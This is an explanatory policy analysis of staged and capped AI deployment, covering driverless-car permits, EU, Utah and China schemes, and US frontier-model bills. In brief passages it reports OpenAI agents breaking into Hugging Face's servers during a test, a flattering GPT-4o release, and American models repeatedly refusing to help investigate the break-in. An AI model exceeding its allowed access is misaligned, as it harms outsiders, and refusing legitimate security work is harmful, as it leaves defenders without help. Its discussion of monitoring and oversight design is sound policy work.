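A more serious reservation about the 2026 result is that it measures society's welfare by the regulator's beliefs, and so assumes the regulator is right about the risks. If the optimistic developers were right instead, compulsory testing would delay good products and might block some.

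### What waiting costs

A cap keeps people from using a product that is usually fine. In the example with 100 million users, a 1% cap for 82 days prevents about 8.1 billion user-days of use by the other 99 million people. If the product has the fault, those would also have been user-days of exposure to it. The cap is therefore worthwhile only if the harm per user-day from the fault, multiplied by the chance that the product has it, exceeds the benefit per user-day. If one release in ten has such a fault, the harm has to be more than ten times the benefit.

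A steady five-year rollout forgoes about 91 billion user-days of use, far more than a short, strict cap followed by quick expansion, and protects slightly less against this fault. The short cap is better when faults show early, but the slow rollout is better against faults that take years to find. If detection and correction took two years, exposure would be about 15 billion user-days in the five-year rollout, but 65 billion if the company lifted its cap after 82 days.

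In one respect, these figures overstate what people lose when an AI model is delayed. People waiting for a new model can usually keep using the old one, so they lose only the improvement. That loss may be tiny for a small chatbot update, but it could be large for the first system that reads a certain kind of scan reliably.

Guerreiro and colleagues argued in 2023 that compulsory testing is nearly optimal in practice because the test takes up only a small part of an algorithm's useful life. The argument is less convincing for models that companies replace quickly. If a model is on the market for eight months, a two-month test takes up a quarter of that time.

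Acemoglu and Lensman's argument that short delays lose little of a technology's value has a different weakness, because the household in their model lives for ever and can wait. In their example, the first year accounts for only 1.4% of the present value of everything the new technology will ever produce, or 0.2% if it improves faster. But a patient who needs a correct diagnosis this year gains nothing from the technology's output decades from now.

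Less skilled or less experienced workers would also lose most from delay, since AI raised their productivity most in several studies that Gans cites. He considers the evidence for such benefits firmer than the evidence for harm, which was a fair description in early 2024. Liability can cause similar losses. In research that Gans cites, patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

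According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), every rule for pacing AI fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain. A law that let a release grow only when evidence of safety arrived would limit the risk, but customers wouldn't know how long they would wait. With a fixed waiting period, they would know the date but not how safe the product would be by then. A cap on the release's size that lapsed on a set date, unless the authority had found evidence of a fault, would limit the wait and still catch the faults that show early.

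## Laws that already stage or cap the use of AI systems

Several governments already limit how widely companies may use certain AI systems while people are still finding faults in them. California's three-stage scheme for driverless cars is the most developed. In November 2026, the state used it to take Waymo's cars off freeways but left them on city streets. The other schemes are simpler, and some are voluntary.

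| Scheme | Limit | Evidence for expansion | Who decides | Cause of a step back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's driverless-car permits | Places, road types, speeds, hours and vehicle models | Test miles and a safety case | Department of Motor Vehicles; Public Utilities Commission for paid rides | Unreasonable risk or an imminent hazard |
| US exemptions from vehicle safety standards | 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer | None; the number is fixed | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | The exemption no longer serves the public interest |
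| EU real-world tests | The time, places and people in the test plan | Conformity assessment before sale | An authority approves the test; often the provider alone decides on sale | A serious incident or a broken condition |
| EU sandboxes | Whatever the sandbox plan sets | Conformity assessment, with the sandbox results as support | The authority that runs the sandbox | A significant risk that nobody can reduce |
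| Utah's agreements | Number and type of users, area and time | Results under the agreement | Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency concerned | Harm to consumers |
| China's filing | Launch to the public | A security assessment | Cyberspace Administration of China | Unlawful content or another breach |

### California's three permits

In California, a company first tests its autonomous vehicles with a driver in the seat, then without one, and then deploys them to the public. Before April 2026, the rules did not specify how much driving each stage required, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The California DMV announced a minimum of 50,000 miles in each test phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen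 Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

Fifty thousand miles is a short test for rare faults. If human drivers have an injury crash about once every 250,000 miles, a car that is equally safe has an 82% chance of driving 50,000 miles without one, and a car twice as dangerous has a 67% chance.

The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to provide more than the number of miles driven. The company must describe its safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe, and the supporting evidence. It must also submit data on collisions, cars that got stuck in traffic, and hard braking. Hard braking is useful to track because it happens far more often than crashes and sometimes indicates a near miss. The DMV can consult outside experts, and it approves the application if satisfied that the car poses no unreasonable risk.

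A permit covers only the conditions the company designed the car for, termed its operational design domain in the rules. The company needs a new approval to add an area or a type of road, raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, change the hours of operation or use another vehicle model. For light vehicles, the new approval requires at least another 25,000 test miles.

California's list of changes that need approval does not include the number of cars, so a company can go from 100 cars to 5,000 in an approved area without asking. The state therefore stages deployment by place and operating conditions much more than by fleet size. The list also leaves out new versions of the driving software, so a faulty update could reach a whole fleet about as quickly as a faulty model reaches a chatbot's users. However, the DMV can suspend a permit if a company deploys autonomous functions that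 it has not disclosed.

Once the cars are in service, the company must send the DMV crash reports and quarterly figures on miles driven and on cars that got stuck. Police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice, which the company must pass on to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. According to the State Assembly's paper, the notices carry no specified penalty.

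### How long the stages took

Waymo received California's first permit for testing without a driver in October 2018 (Automotive Fleet, *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, 2018). It could not charge passengers for driverless rides until August 2023, almost five years later. Much of that time presumably went into making the cars work, so not all of it should be counted as regulatory delay.

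Paid rides need a second approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, which reviews passenger safety and leaves road safety to the DMV. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates of each application.

| What Waymo asked for | Application | Approval | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paid driverless service, in San Francisco and nearby | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
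| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| Further parts of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

The last application took so long partly because the commission's staff asked in May how Waymo stops children from riding alone and protects passengers during major disruptions. Waymo had also waited more than two months after the DMV's approval before applying. It had told CBS News, in *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, that it would welcome its first San Diego riders in mid-2026, so the second approval probably delayed its launch there by only weeks.

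Truck companies have a stronger complaint, because California banned driverless vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more until April 2026. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that the state had lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona, which already had rules. The industry won some concessions while the DMV was drafting its rules. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department dropped a plan to make truck companies list every route and kept test permits valid for two years. It also stopped requiring a report each time a car left autonomous mode, because many of those events were routine and revealed little about safety.

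Cities have complained that the scheme is too lax. San Diego's transit agency protested Waymo's latest expansion, arguing that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys and that local governments should have a say. The commission's staff rejected the protest because it raised policy questions that they could not reopen in a review of one company's safety plan.

The agency's worry about stalled cars had some basis. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A large fleet confused by dark traffic lights can obstruct a city, whereas ten cars would only have been a nuisance. A small first stage is therefore poor at revealing faults that become serious only when there are many cars. California's permits don't require another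 review as a fleet grows.

### When the DMV could only suspend or revoke

By June 2026 the DMV had acted against only two companies. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the department withdrew the company's permit. The car crashed because a rare combination of errors involving the rounding of small numbers had shut down its driving system. The federal recall that followed covered three vehicles. The small release worked about as well as one can, because it exposed a fault that testers would have struggled to anticipate while almost no cars had it.

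The other company was Cruise, then owned by General Motors. In August 2023, days after Cruise got permission to expand its paid service, its cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV could only suspend or revoke the permit, which seemed too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

On 2 October a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. Cruise never got the permits back, and its robotaxi service closed.

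The 2026 rules give the DMV intermediate options. It can reduce the size of a fleet, exclude an area or a type of road, shorten operating hours or require a person in the car. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can impose these restrictions immediately, and requesting a hearing does not delay them.

### The freeway restriction on Waymo

Waymo introduced freeway rides gradually. The first passengers, in November 2025, were people who had opted in to new features, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). A Waymo spokesperson told Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, that the company had already been driving on California's freeways for years when these rides began.

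Waymo's cars had trouble with construction zones. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026, and in June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen cases of cars driving into closed work zones. It resumed the rides in late July after updating the software.

The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state on 11 November. On 5 November, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. On 6 November, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The public did not learn of the ban until 17 November.

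MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV's freeway restriction will last until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the roads they are meant to drive on. The DMV has given no date for lifting it. The order covers only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. It is still testing on freeways with specialists in the cars.

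The DMV's speed is impressive compared with the EU's procedure for high-risk systems, which sets no deadline for an authority to finish its evaluation. More importantly, the DMV acted before anyone had been hurt. Waymo says the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, so most of the AI incident laws would not require a report of an equivalent event. The DMV could also remove the dangerous use without shutting down a service that provides more than half a million rides a week across the country.

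The episode also shows the limits of the evidence behind these decisions. Years of driving had not exposed the problem well enough before the vehicles carried passengers, and the July repair did not fix it.

### The safety record

Waymo's own figures, which Potter cites, show 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the miles it has driven without anyone at the wheel. These figures are averages over all kinds of driving, so a car can be much safer than a person overall and still be worse at recognising a closed lane.

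The State Assembly's paper counts 218 injury crashes and two deaths that companies have reported to NHTSA since 2021. It classes seven of the crashes as serious. Without the number of miles driven and a comparable figure for human drivers, the count does not show whether the cars are safe. Neither set of figures compares companies that had to pass through stages with companies that did not, so they can't show how much of the safety record is due to California's permits.

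### The federal cap on exempted vehicles

The United States caps the number of some driverless cars, mainly because of their equipment rather than their software. Federal safety standards assume a human driver and require equipment such as mirrors. A company that wants to sell a car without this equipment needs an exemption from NHTSA, and must usually show that the car is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards.

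Each manufacturer may sell no more than 2,500 vehicles under such an exemption in any 12 months. An exemption lasts up to two years, and the company can apply to renew it. In 2020 the delivery company Nuro received the first one for a driverless vehicle, a small van with no room for people. NHTSA can end an exemption that no longer serves the public interest, but even good evidence doesn't allow it to raise the 2,500-vehicle limit.

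Congress set the cap long before driverless cars existed, and manufacturers have wanted a higher one for years. In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have raised it to 25,000 vehicles in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 after that. Each increase would have depended on the date rather than the cars' performance, but the bill never passed the Senate. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, also a House bill, would raise the cap to 90,000.

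The cap also doesn't apply to most of the driverless cars on the road. Waymo's cars have steering wheels and pedals, so they meet the standards and the company can run as many as it likes. The cap counts vehicles rather than miles, even though a robotaxi that works all day exposes far more people to faulty driving software than a private car that is mostly parked. The cap is therefore a poor limit on that exposure, though it is easy to enforce because every vehicle has an identification number.

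### Real-world tests and sandboxes in the EU

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act lets a provider test a high-risk system on real people before completing the conformity assessment. The provider writes a plan, which must cover the "geographical, population and temporal scope" of the test, according to the definition that Osborne Clarke reproduces. If the market surveillance authority does not respond within 30 days, the test counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.

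A test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it once by another six after explaining why to the authority. Participants must give informed consent and can leave at any time. The police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then the test must not negatively affect participants. It must also be possible to reverse or ignore the system's decisions. For example, if a recruitment system under test rejects someone, a recruiter must be able to put that person back on the list.

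The provider must report a serious incident during the test as it would for a product on sale. It must reduce the risk immediately or, if it cannot, suspend the test until it has done so or end it. Under Article 76, the authority can also suspend or end the test, or require changes to it.

The Digital Omnibus widened these rules in July 2026, according to the text from the Future of Life Institute. Article 60 used to cover only the uses in Annex III and now extends to many regulated products, such as lifts. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for vehicles, aircraft and other products under separate EU safety laws. The provider and the authority must agree on the plan, so the authority's silence does not count as approval. Article 60a keeps the time limit and the consent rule but omits the condition that people can reverse the system's decisions, presumably because some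 decisions, such as a car's turn, cannot be reversed.

These tests limit exposure, but a provider can skip them, complete its conformity assessment and sell to the whole EU on the same day. The Act sets no maximum number of participants, so the limit is whatever the provider proposes and the authority accepts.

Regulatory sandboxes are also voluntary. In a sandbox, a provider develops or tests its system for a limited time under an authority's supervision, following a plan the two have agreed on. The authority can stop the work if it finds a significant risk that cannot be reduced. At the end, the provider gets a report it can use to help show compliance. A provider that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no fines under the Act, which makes it easier to be candid about faults.

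The Omnibus gave member states until 2 August 2027, a year later than before, to have at least one sandbox in operation. The AI Office may also open one for the systems it supervises. Small and medium-sized companies get priority in the AI Office's sandbox, so it may do little for the products with the most users.

### Utah's agreements

Utah offers companies relief from a state rule in return for limits on how they use AI. Under its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, each agreement must specify the relief, the safeguards, and limits on the number and types of users of the AI and where it can be used. An agreement lasts up to 12 months and can be extended once for the same length. The company must immediately report any incident that harms consumers, and the state may then remove the company from the programme.

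Under the agreement with Doctronic, a health company, its AI renews prescriptions for common medicines, which normally requires a clinician. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the AI can renew prescriptions in that class on its own.

This is staged deployment, since a set number of renewals triggers the next step and each kind of risk is counted separately. The number is rather small, though. If the physicians found no mistakes in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. That rate may be acceptable for a harmless skin cream, but it probably isn't for a blood thinner.

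Utah can ask a company for limits because the company wants relief from existing law. A company whose product already complies has no reason to sign an agreement, so this approach works best in fields such as medicine, where the law would otherwise prohibit the use.

### China's check before launch

Under rules in force since August 2023, China requires a company to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The other schemes mostly do not cover such services. China's rules exempt research and internal business use.

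The assessment focuses on the content of the model's answers. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies are to test the model with at least 1,000 questions, drawn from a bank of at least 2,000, and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. Many of the grounds for judging an answer unacceptable are political, so passing reveals little about whether a model could, for example, break into a computer network.

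Once a service has passed, there are no further stages in which the authorities limit the number of users while they watch for problems. They can still order a provider to correct or suspend a service that breaks the rules. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, after receiving approval. By the company's count, the chatbot answered more than 33 million questions in the first 24 hours.

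The check hasn't kept many products off the market. China's Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. That figure leaves out applications that companies withdrew or never made, so it doesn't measure the check's burden on companies.

### What would work for a general-purpose model

California's separate permission for each kind of road is probably the most useful feature to copy. Rules for general-purpose models could similarly require separate permission for each kind of activity, since answering questions, running code, spending money and logging in to other people's computers carry very different risks, and a provider can allow one without the others. Evidence that a model answers questions safely would not count as evidence that it can safely log in to other people's computers, just as miles on city streets did not prepare Waymo's cars well enough for freeway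 construction zones.

Partial restrictions would also carry over to hosted models, and should be easier to apply there. The DMV needed Waymo's cooperation to keep thousands of cars off certain roads, while the provider of a hosted model can switch off one tool for everybody from its own servers. A cap on users is also fairly easy to apply, because people log in, though some have several accounts. Whether such a cap would prevent much harm depends on how the fault is discovered, as the user-days calculation showed.

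The evidence is much harder to copy. Miles driven work as a measure because cars do one thing, people have driven them for a century, and crashes per mile allow a fair comparison. No such unit exists for a general-purpose model. Fifty thousand conversations about recipes don't show how it behaves when it controls a company's email. A regulator could set a count for one defined use, as Utah did for prescriptions, but would need hundreds of counts to cover everything people do with ChatGPT.

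Consent is also a problem for a model that writes messages or browses websites, because its use affects people who haven't agreed to it and whom the provider can't identify. By contrast, the EU can require consent for a test of recruitment software because there is a list of applicants.

Driverless cars are also easier to oversee because they operate in a physical place. A regulator can limit them to one city, and any damage they do happens in public, where their number plates can be seen. On Interstate 280, officers could see which vehicle was not responding to them, and another driver filmed it. By contrast, Hugging Face could not tell whose AI agents had broken into its servers in July.

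## Proposals to stage or cap the release of frontier models

As of early December 2026, no enacted law or pending bill appears to require developers to release general-purpose AI models in stages. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice lists gradual release as only one of several options. Lawmakers who want to control release have mostly proposed a single yes-or-no decision before a model goes on the market. After approval, the developer could offer the model to everyone the same day.

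A gate relies on evidence from before release, so it can't catch a fault that appears only in use. It would probably have let through the flattering version of GPT-4o, which had done well in OpenAI's own tests. In a staged release, each decision about widening access can draw on evidence from the smaller group already using the model.

The closest thing to a staged-release policy in the United States is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, describes a sequence in which the government gets access to a model for up to 30 days, then "trusted partners" get access, for instance to protect critical infrastructure. The sequence applies only to models whose hacking capabilities exceed a threshold that the government sets through classified tests.

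A May draft of the order allowed the government 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the law firm Fenwick, points out that the public usually gets a model after the partners do, so the whole delay can be longer than 30 days. The order doesn't limit the number of partners or specify what anyone should learn from them before the public release. It also may not be read as authorising compulsory licences or permits.

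### Making the developer justify its decision

The mildest design lets the company decide whether to stage or cap a release but requires it to explain how it decides. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a bill of this kind in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

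The bill would require large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers how they use test results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. Every frontier developer would also have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time it deploys the model. A "substantial modification" would require another report. The bill defines this as a significant change in how the company deploys the model that calls for a new risk assessment, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights. Giving a chatbot access to people's email might therefore require a new report. Growing from one million to 100 million users probably wouldn't, although the definition leaves some room for argument.

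Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, the very largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The case for this approach is that developers know their models best and outsiders can check their work.

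Critics doubt that explanation is enough. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups argued that the government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the FRONTIER Act would let officials see a lot but act only on large events.

The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary could presumably limit a model to vetted customers and loosen that limit as evidence came in, which would amount to a staged release. But the bill uses California's threshold for a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over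 $1 billion in damage), so few faults would qualify while they were still easy to correct.

The FRONTIER Act also gives few details about the office that would implement it. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, a single line in the definitions creates the new under secretary, who would have 180 days to write the main rules.

One of those rules, which would set minimum requirements for the companies' frameworks, could make the bill more useful for staging. The frameworks already have to describe how a company decides on deployment. The under secretary's rule could also require the company to state how many people will get a new model first, what it will measure and what would make it stop the release. This would take a few pages, and the annual auditor could check whether the company kept to the plan.

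### Banning release at unreasonable risk

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down, and assess its risks and add safeguards before release. A state Assembly committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025) notes that the bill would also have prohibited anyone from releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

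Scott Wiener, the bill's author, argued that the leading laboratories had already promised to test their models for such dangers, so the law mostly required them to keep that promise. Laboratories are most tempted to break such a promise when a competitor is about to launch, and a ban would have applied to the competitor too.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, regardless of where people used them, and so might give the public a false sense of security while a smaller, specialised model caused harm. Many developers complained that nobody could know in advance which risks a court would consider unreasonable.

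Defenders of the reasonable care standard reply that companies already operate under it. Car makers, for example, must take reasonable care even though no statute lists every precaution. But courts can compare a car maker's precautions with a century of industry practice. Frontier model developers have a much shorter record, and their practices change every few months.

New York got as far as enacting a release ban. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A rewrite of the act in March 2026 removed the ban before it had bound any developer.

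Such a ban sets a condition for release, but it can also push a developer towards releasing in stages. Suppose a model is good enough at biology to help someone make a pathogen. Releasing it to everyone might pose an unreasonable risk even if offering it to 50 hospital laboratories would not, so the developer could lawfully start with the laboratories. It would still have to judge for itself when a wider release had become reasonable, and a court would normally review that judgement only after the release.

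### Letting the government test first

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill in September 2025 that would bar developers from deploying an advanced AI system unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department would have 90 days to begin standardised tests, some of them classified, for the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". The bill does not require a model to reach any particular result in these tests. The sponsors want a federal body to look for threats to infrastructure, jobs and civil liberties, and to give Congress evidence for permanent rules.

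U.S. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, has a similar gap before release. A provider would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before releasing it. Companies that run power grids or hospitals, and the firms that write their software, could also test the model's effect on their systems before the public got it.

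This is the closest any published federal bill comes to a first stage of release. However, the operators would be testing what the model can do to their systems, not using it in their daily work, and nobody would have to wait for their results. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), points out that the bill doesn't make release depend on the NSA finishing its tests or require the provider to fix problems found in them.

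The plan that Office of Sen. Warner (2026) describes as a mandatory secure testing environment would make only access mandatory. A provider that refused access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the NSA's guidance. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that minimum is about 0.2% of daily revenue. Before suing, the Attorney General would have to give the provider seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over, and having to withdraw it would probably worry a company more than the fine.

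Opponents of government testing worry that it will delay releases and that agencies may lack the staff to test every model. They can also point out that a three-week test will miss most faults that develop slowly. Warner's bill largely avoids delay because the provider can release on day 22 regardless of what the NSA has done. But a government tester who found something alarming on day 20 could therefore only offer advice.

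A group of senators considered a draft bill that would have required companies to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A company could have challenged the decision in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary might have been able to demand proof of reasonable precautions.

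The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Senator Amy Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while leading companies had proposed an industry body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. An industry body could hire specialists more easily, but its members would pay for tests of their own products.

Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner says AI safety can't wait* that on 24 September Warner was still planning to ask the Senate for compulsory testing. Five days later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election. In October, Anthropic offered lawmakers its own draft bill, which would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion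 in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

| Proposal | Status | What it would do at release |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, but voluntary | Invites developers to give the government up to 30 days, then trusted partners |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Requires a published report; allows emergency limits at imminent catastrophic risk |
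| SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Bans release at unreasonable risk |
| Original RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; ban removed March 2026 | Bans release at unreasonable risk |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Introduced September 2025 | Bans release unless the developer takes part in federal tests |
| Secure AI Development Act | Introduced July 2026 | Requires NSA access 21 days before release |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Unpublished; talks stalled in September 2026 | Lets the government block certain models it judges unsafe |
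| Anthropic's draft | Offered to lawmakers in October 2026 | Lets the government block a model at imminent catastrophic risk |

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers would go further than any of these, permanently banning superintelligence and creating a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The ban would not settle how companies should release other AI systems.

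### Approval in phases, as with medicines

Drug regulators have staged patients' exposure to new drugs for decades. In the United States, a company usually tests a new drug on 20 to 100 people, then on up to several hundred, then on a few thousand. It needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to begin these trials and a separate approval to sell the drug. The FDA can halt a trial at any point.

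The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed borrowing from this system in *Safe before sale* (2023). Its main argument was that drug companies have a strong reason to produce good evidence because they can't sell a product until they have shown that it is safe and works. If the burden of proof fell on the regulator instead, a company might benefit from not looking hard for dangers. The institute also valued the long contact between regulator and company, which lets officials learn about a product during its development. It recommended several approval points over a model's life, with monitoring after release.

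Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more sceptical of the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They thought that simply copying FDA approval would suit frontier AI badly. A pill stays the same after approval, but a model can get new tools and instructions every month, which makes it hard to define what the regulator has approved. Nobody knows the full range of harms to test for. Several companies may share responsibility for one system, and harm can spread to people outside the trial.

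The last difficulty is serious for AI agents. A drug trial mostly endangers people who agreed to take part, but an agent in a trial with only 100 users could break into the servers of a company outside the trial. OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face during a test with no public users. A small first stage makes such an event less likely but doesn't limit how bad it can be.

Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval. They expect that regulators will first learn from lighter rules and that better tests will remove some of the obstacles. The FDA's history gives this gradual approach some support, since Congress required proof of safety in 1938 and proof of effectiveness only in 1962. A legislature could similarly begin with one activity whose failures can be measured, such as agents logging in to other people's computers, and exempt ordinary chat.

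### What a phased rule has to settle

A legislature would first have to choose what to cap. Each unit misses some kind of exposure.

| Unit | What it measures well | How exposure can grow under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Users | People who talk to the model directly | One user runs a thousand agents, or one business customer serves a million people |
| Requests | Total activity in a chatbot | A single request sets off a week of work |
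| Agent-hours | Time the model spends acting by itself | A faster version does more in each hour |
| Permitted uses | The kinds of harm that are possible | Any number of people take up a permitted use |

For a chatbot, the number of users is probably a good enough measure for a cap. For agents, a cap on hours combined with a list of permitted tools would track the danger better. The counting period also matters. If a law capped a new model at 25 million monthly users, averaged over the previous year, a model with 100 million users from its first month would take three months to reach the cap.

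The size of each step determines how much harm the regulator risks. If a model works for *n* hours without an incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* per hour, at 95% confidence. Letting it work *g* times as many hours in the next stage could therefore bring about 3*g* incidents, or 30 for a tenfold step and six for a doubling. But getting from 100,000 hours to 100 million takes ten doublings, compared with three tenfold steps, and each step takes time. Each stage should also last a minimum number of days, however quickly the hours add up, because some harms develop slowly.

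Hours without an incident are useful evidence only if somebody would have noticed one, because poor monitoring can also produce a clean record. The developer should have to show that its monitoring would catch incidents, for example by planting fake ones in its logs and reporting how many its monitors found. The regulator could also have an outside evaluator read a random sample of the logs.

A law that phases releases must set a deadline for deciding on each step and specify what happens if the regulator misses it. Under FDA rules, a first drug trial may begin 30 days after the application unless the agency objects, but a company can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. A phased rule for AI could similarly let the small early steps proceed unless the regulator objects, but require approval for the last one. This would keep an understaffed office from blocking every minor release,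 while making someone take responsibility for the step that exposes most people to the model.

The rule also needs a condition for stopping. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. A staged system can use a lower threshold because returning to the previous stage is much less drastic than a shutdown. It could be enough that a model got into an outsider's computer without being instructed to, even if no one was hurt. The rule should also require the developer to freeze the release without waiting for an official order.

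Finally, a staged release requires choosing who gets the model first. Security teams are an obvious choice for a model that is good at hacking, since they can repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. But they need a version that will help them. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Warner, says that in July Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because American models kept refusing.

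Early access is also a commercial advantage. A bank that gets a better model three months before its rivals may gain customers as well as security, and a developer will be tempted to give its biggest clients access first. A law could require developers to publish their criteria for choosing early users and to reserve places for small organisations such as rural hospitals. The first group should also include ordinary users, because they will make mistakes that experts won't.

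### A worked example

Suppose a company has a new model that can use a web browser and log in to accounts. A law lets the company offer chat to everyone from the first day but requires it to release the model's agent functions in stages.

| Stage | Who may use the agent | Cap | Minimum time | Highest incident rate that a clean record leaves plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 vetted organisations | 100,000 agent-hours | 14 days | 1 in 33,000 hours |
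| 2 | Paying customers who volunteer | 1 million agent-hours | 30 days | 1 in 330,000 hours |
| 3 | All paying customers | 10 million agent-hours | 30 days | 1 in 3.3 million hours |
| General release | Everyone | None; expected use is 100 million agent-hours a month | | |

The regulator has seven days to decide after each stage. An incident is any case in which the agent gets into an outsider's system without being instructed to. The plausible rates in the last column apply if the company notices every incident, and are four times as high if it notices only one in four.

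Suppose the agent has a fault that causes an incident every 200,000 hours, and the company notices only one in four of these incidents. There is about a 12% chance that the company finds the fault in stage 1, 63% in stage 2 and 25% in stage 3. The chance that the fault gets through all three stages is negligible.

Correcting the fault takes ten days. If the company had released the agent to everyone at once and kept it running during the repair, about 170 incidents would have occurred in that time. In stage 2, the number is about two, and in stage 3 about 17.

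The company could avoid nearly all of these by switching the agent off during the repair. But after a general release, this would interrupt every customer's work, and managers would hesitate, particularly if they had only one ambiguous report. In stage 2, it would interrupt only volunteers who knew that it might happen. Staging thus makes it easier to stop early, when the evidence is still weak.

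This timetable delays full access to the agent by 95 days. If the company replaces its models every eight months, the delay takes up nearly two-fifths of each model's time on the market. A regulator that applied the timetable to every small update would do a lot of damage for little benefit.

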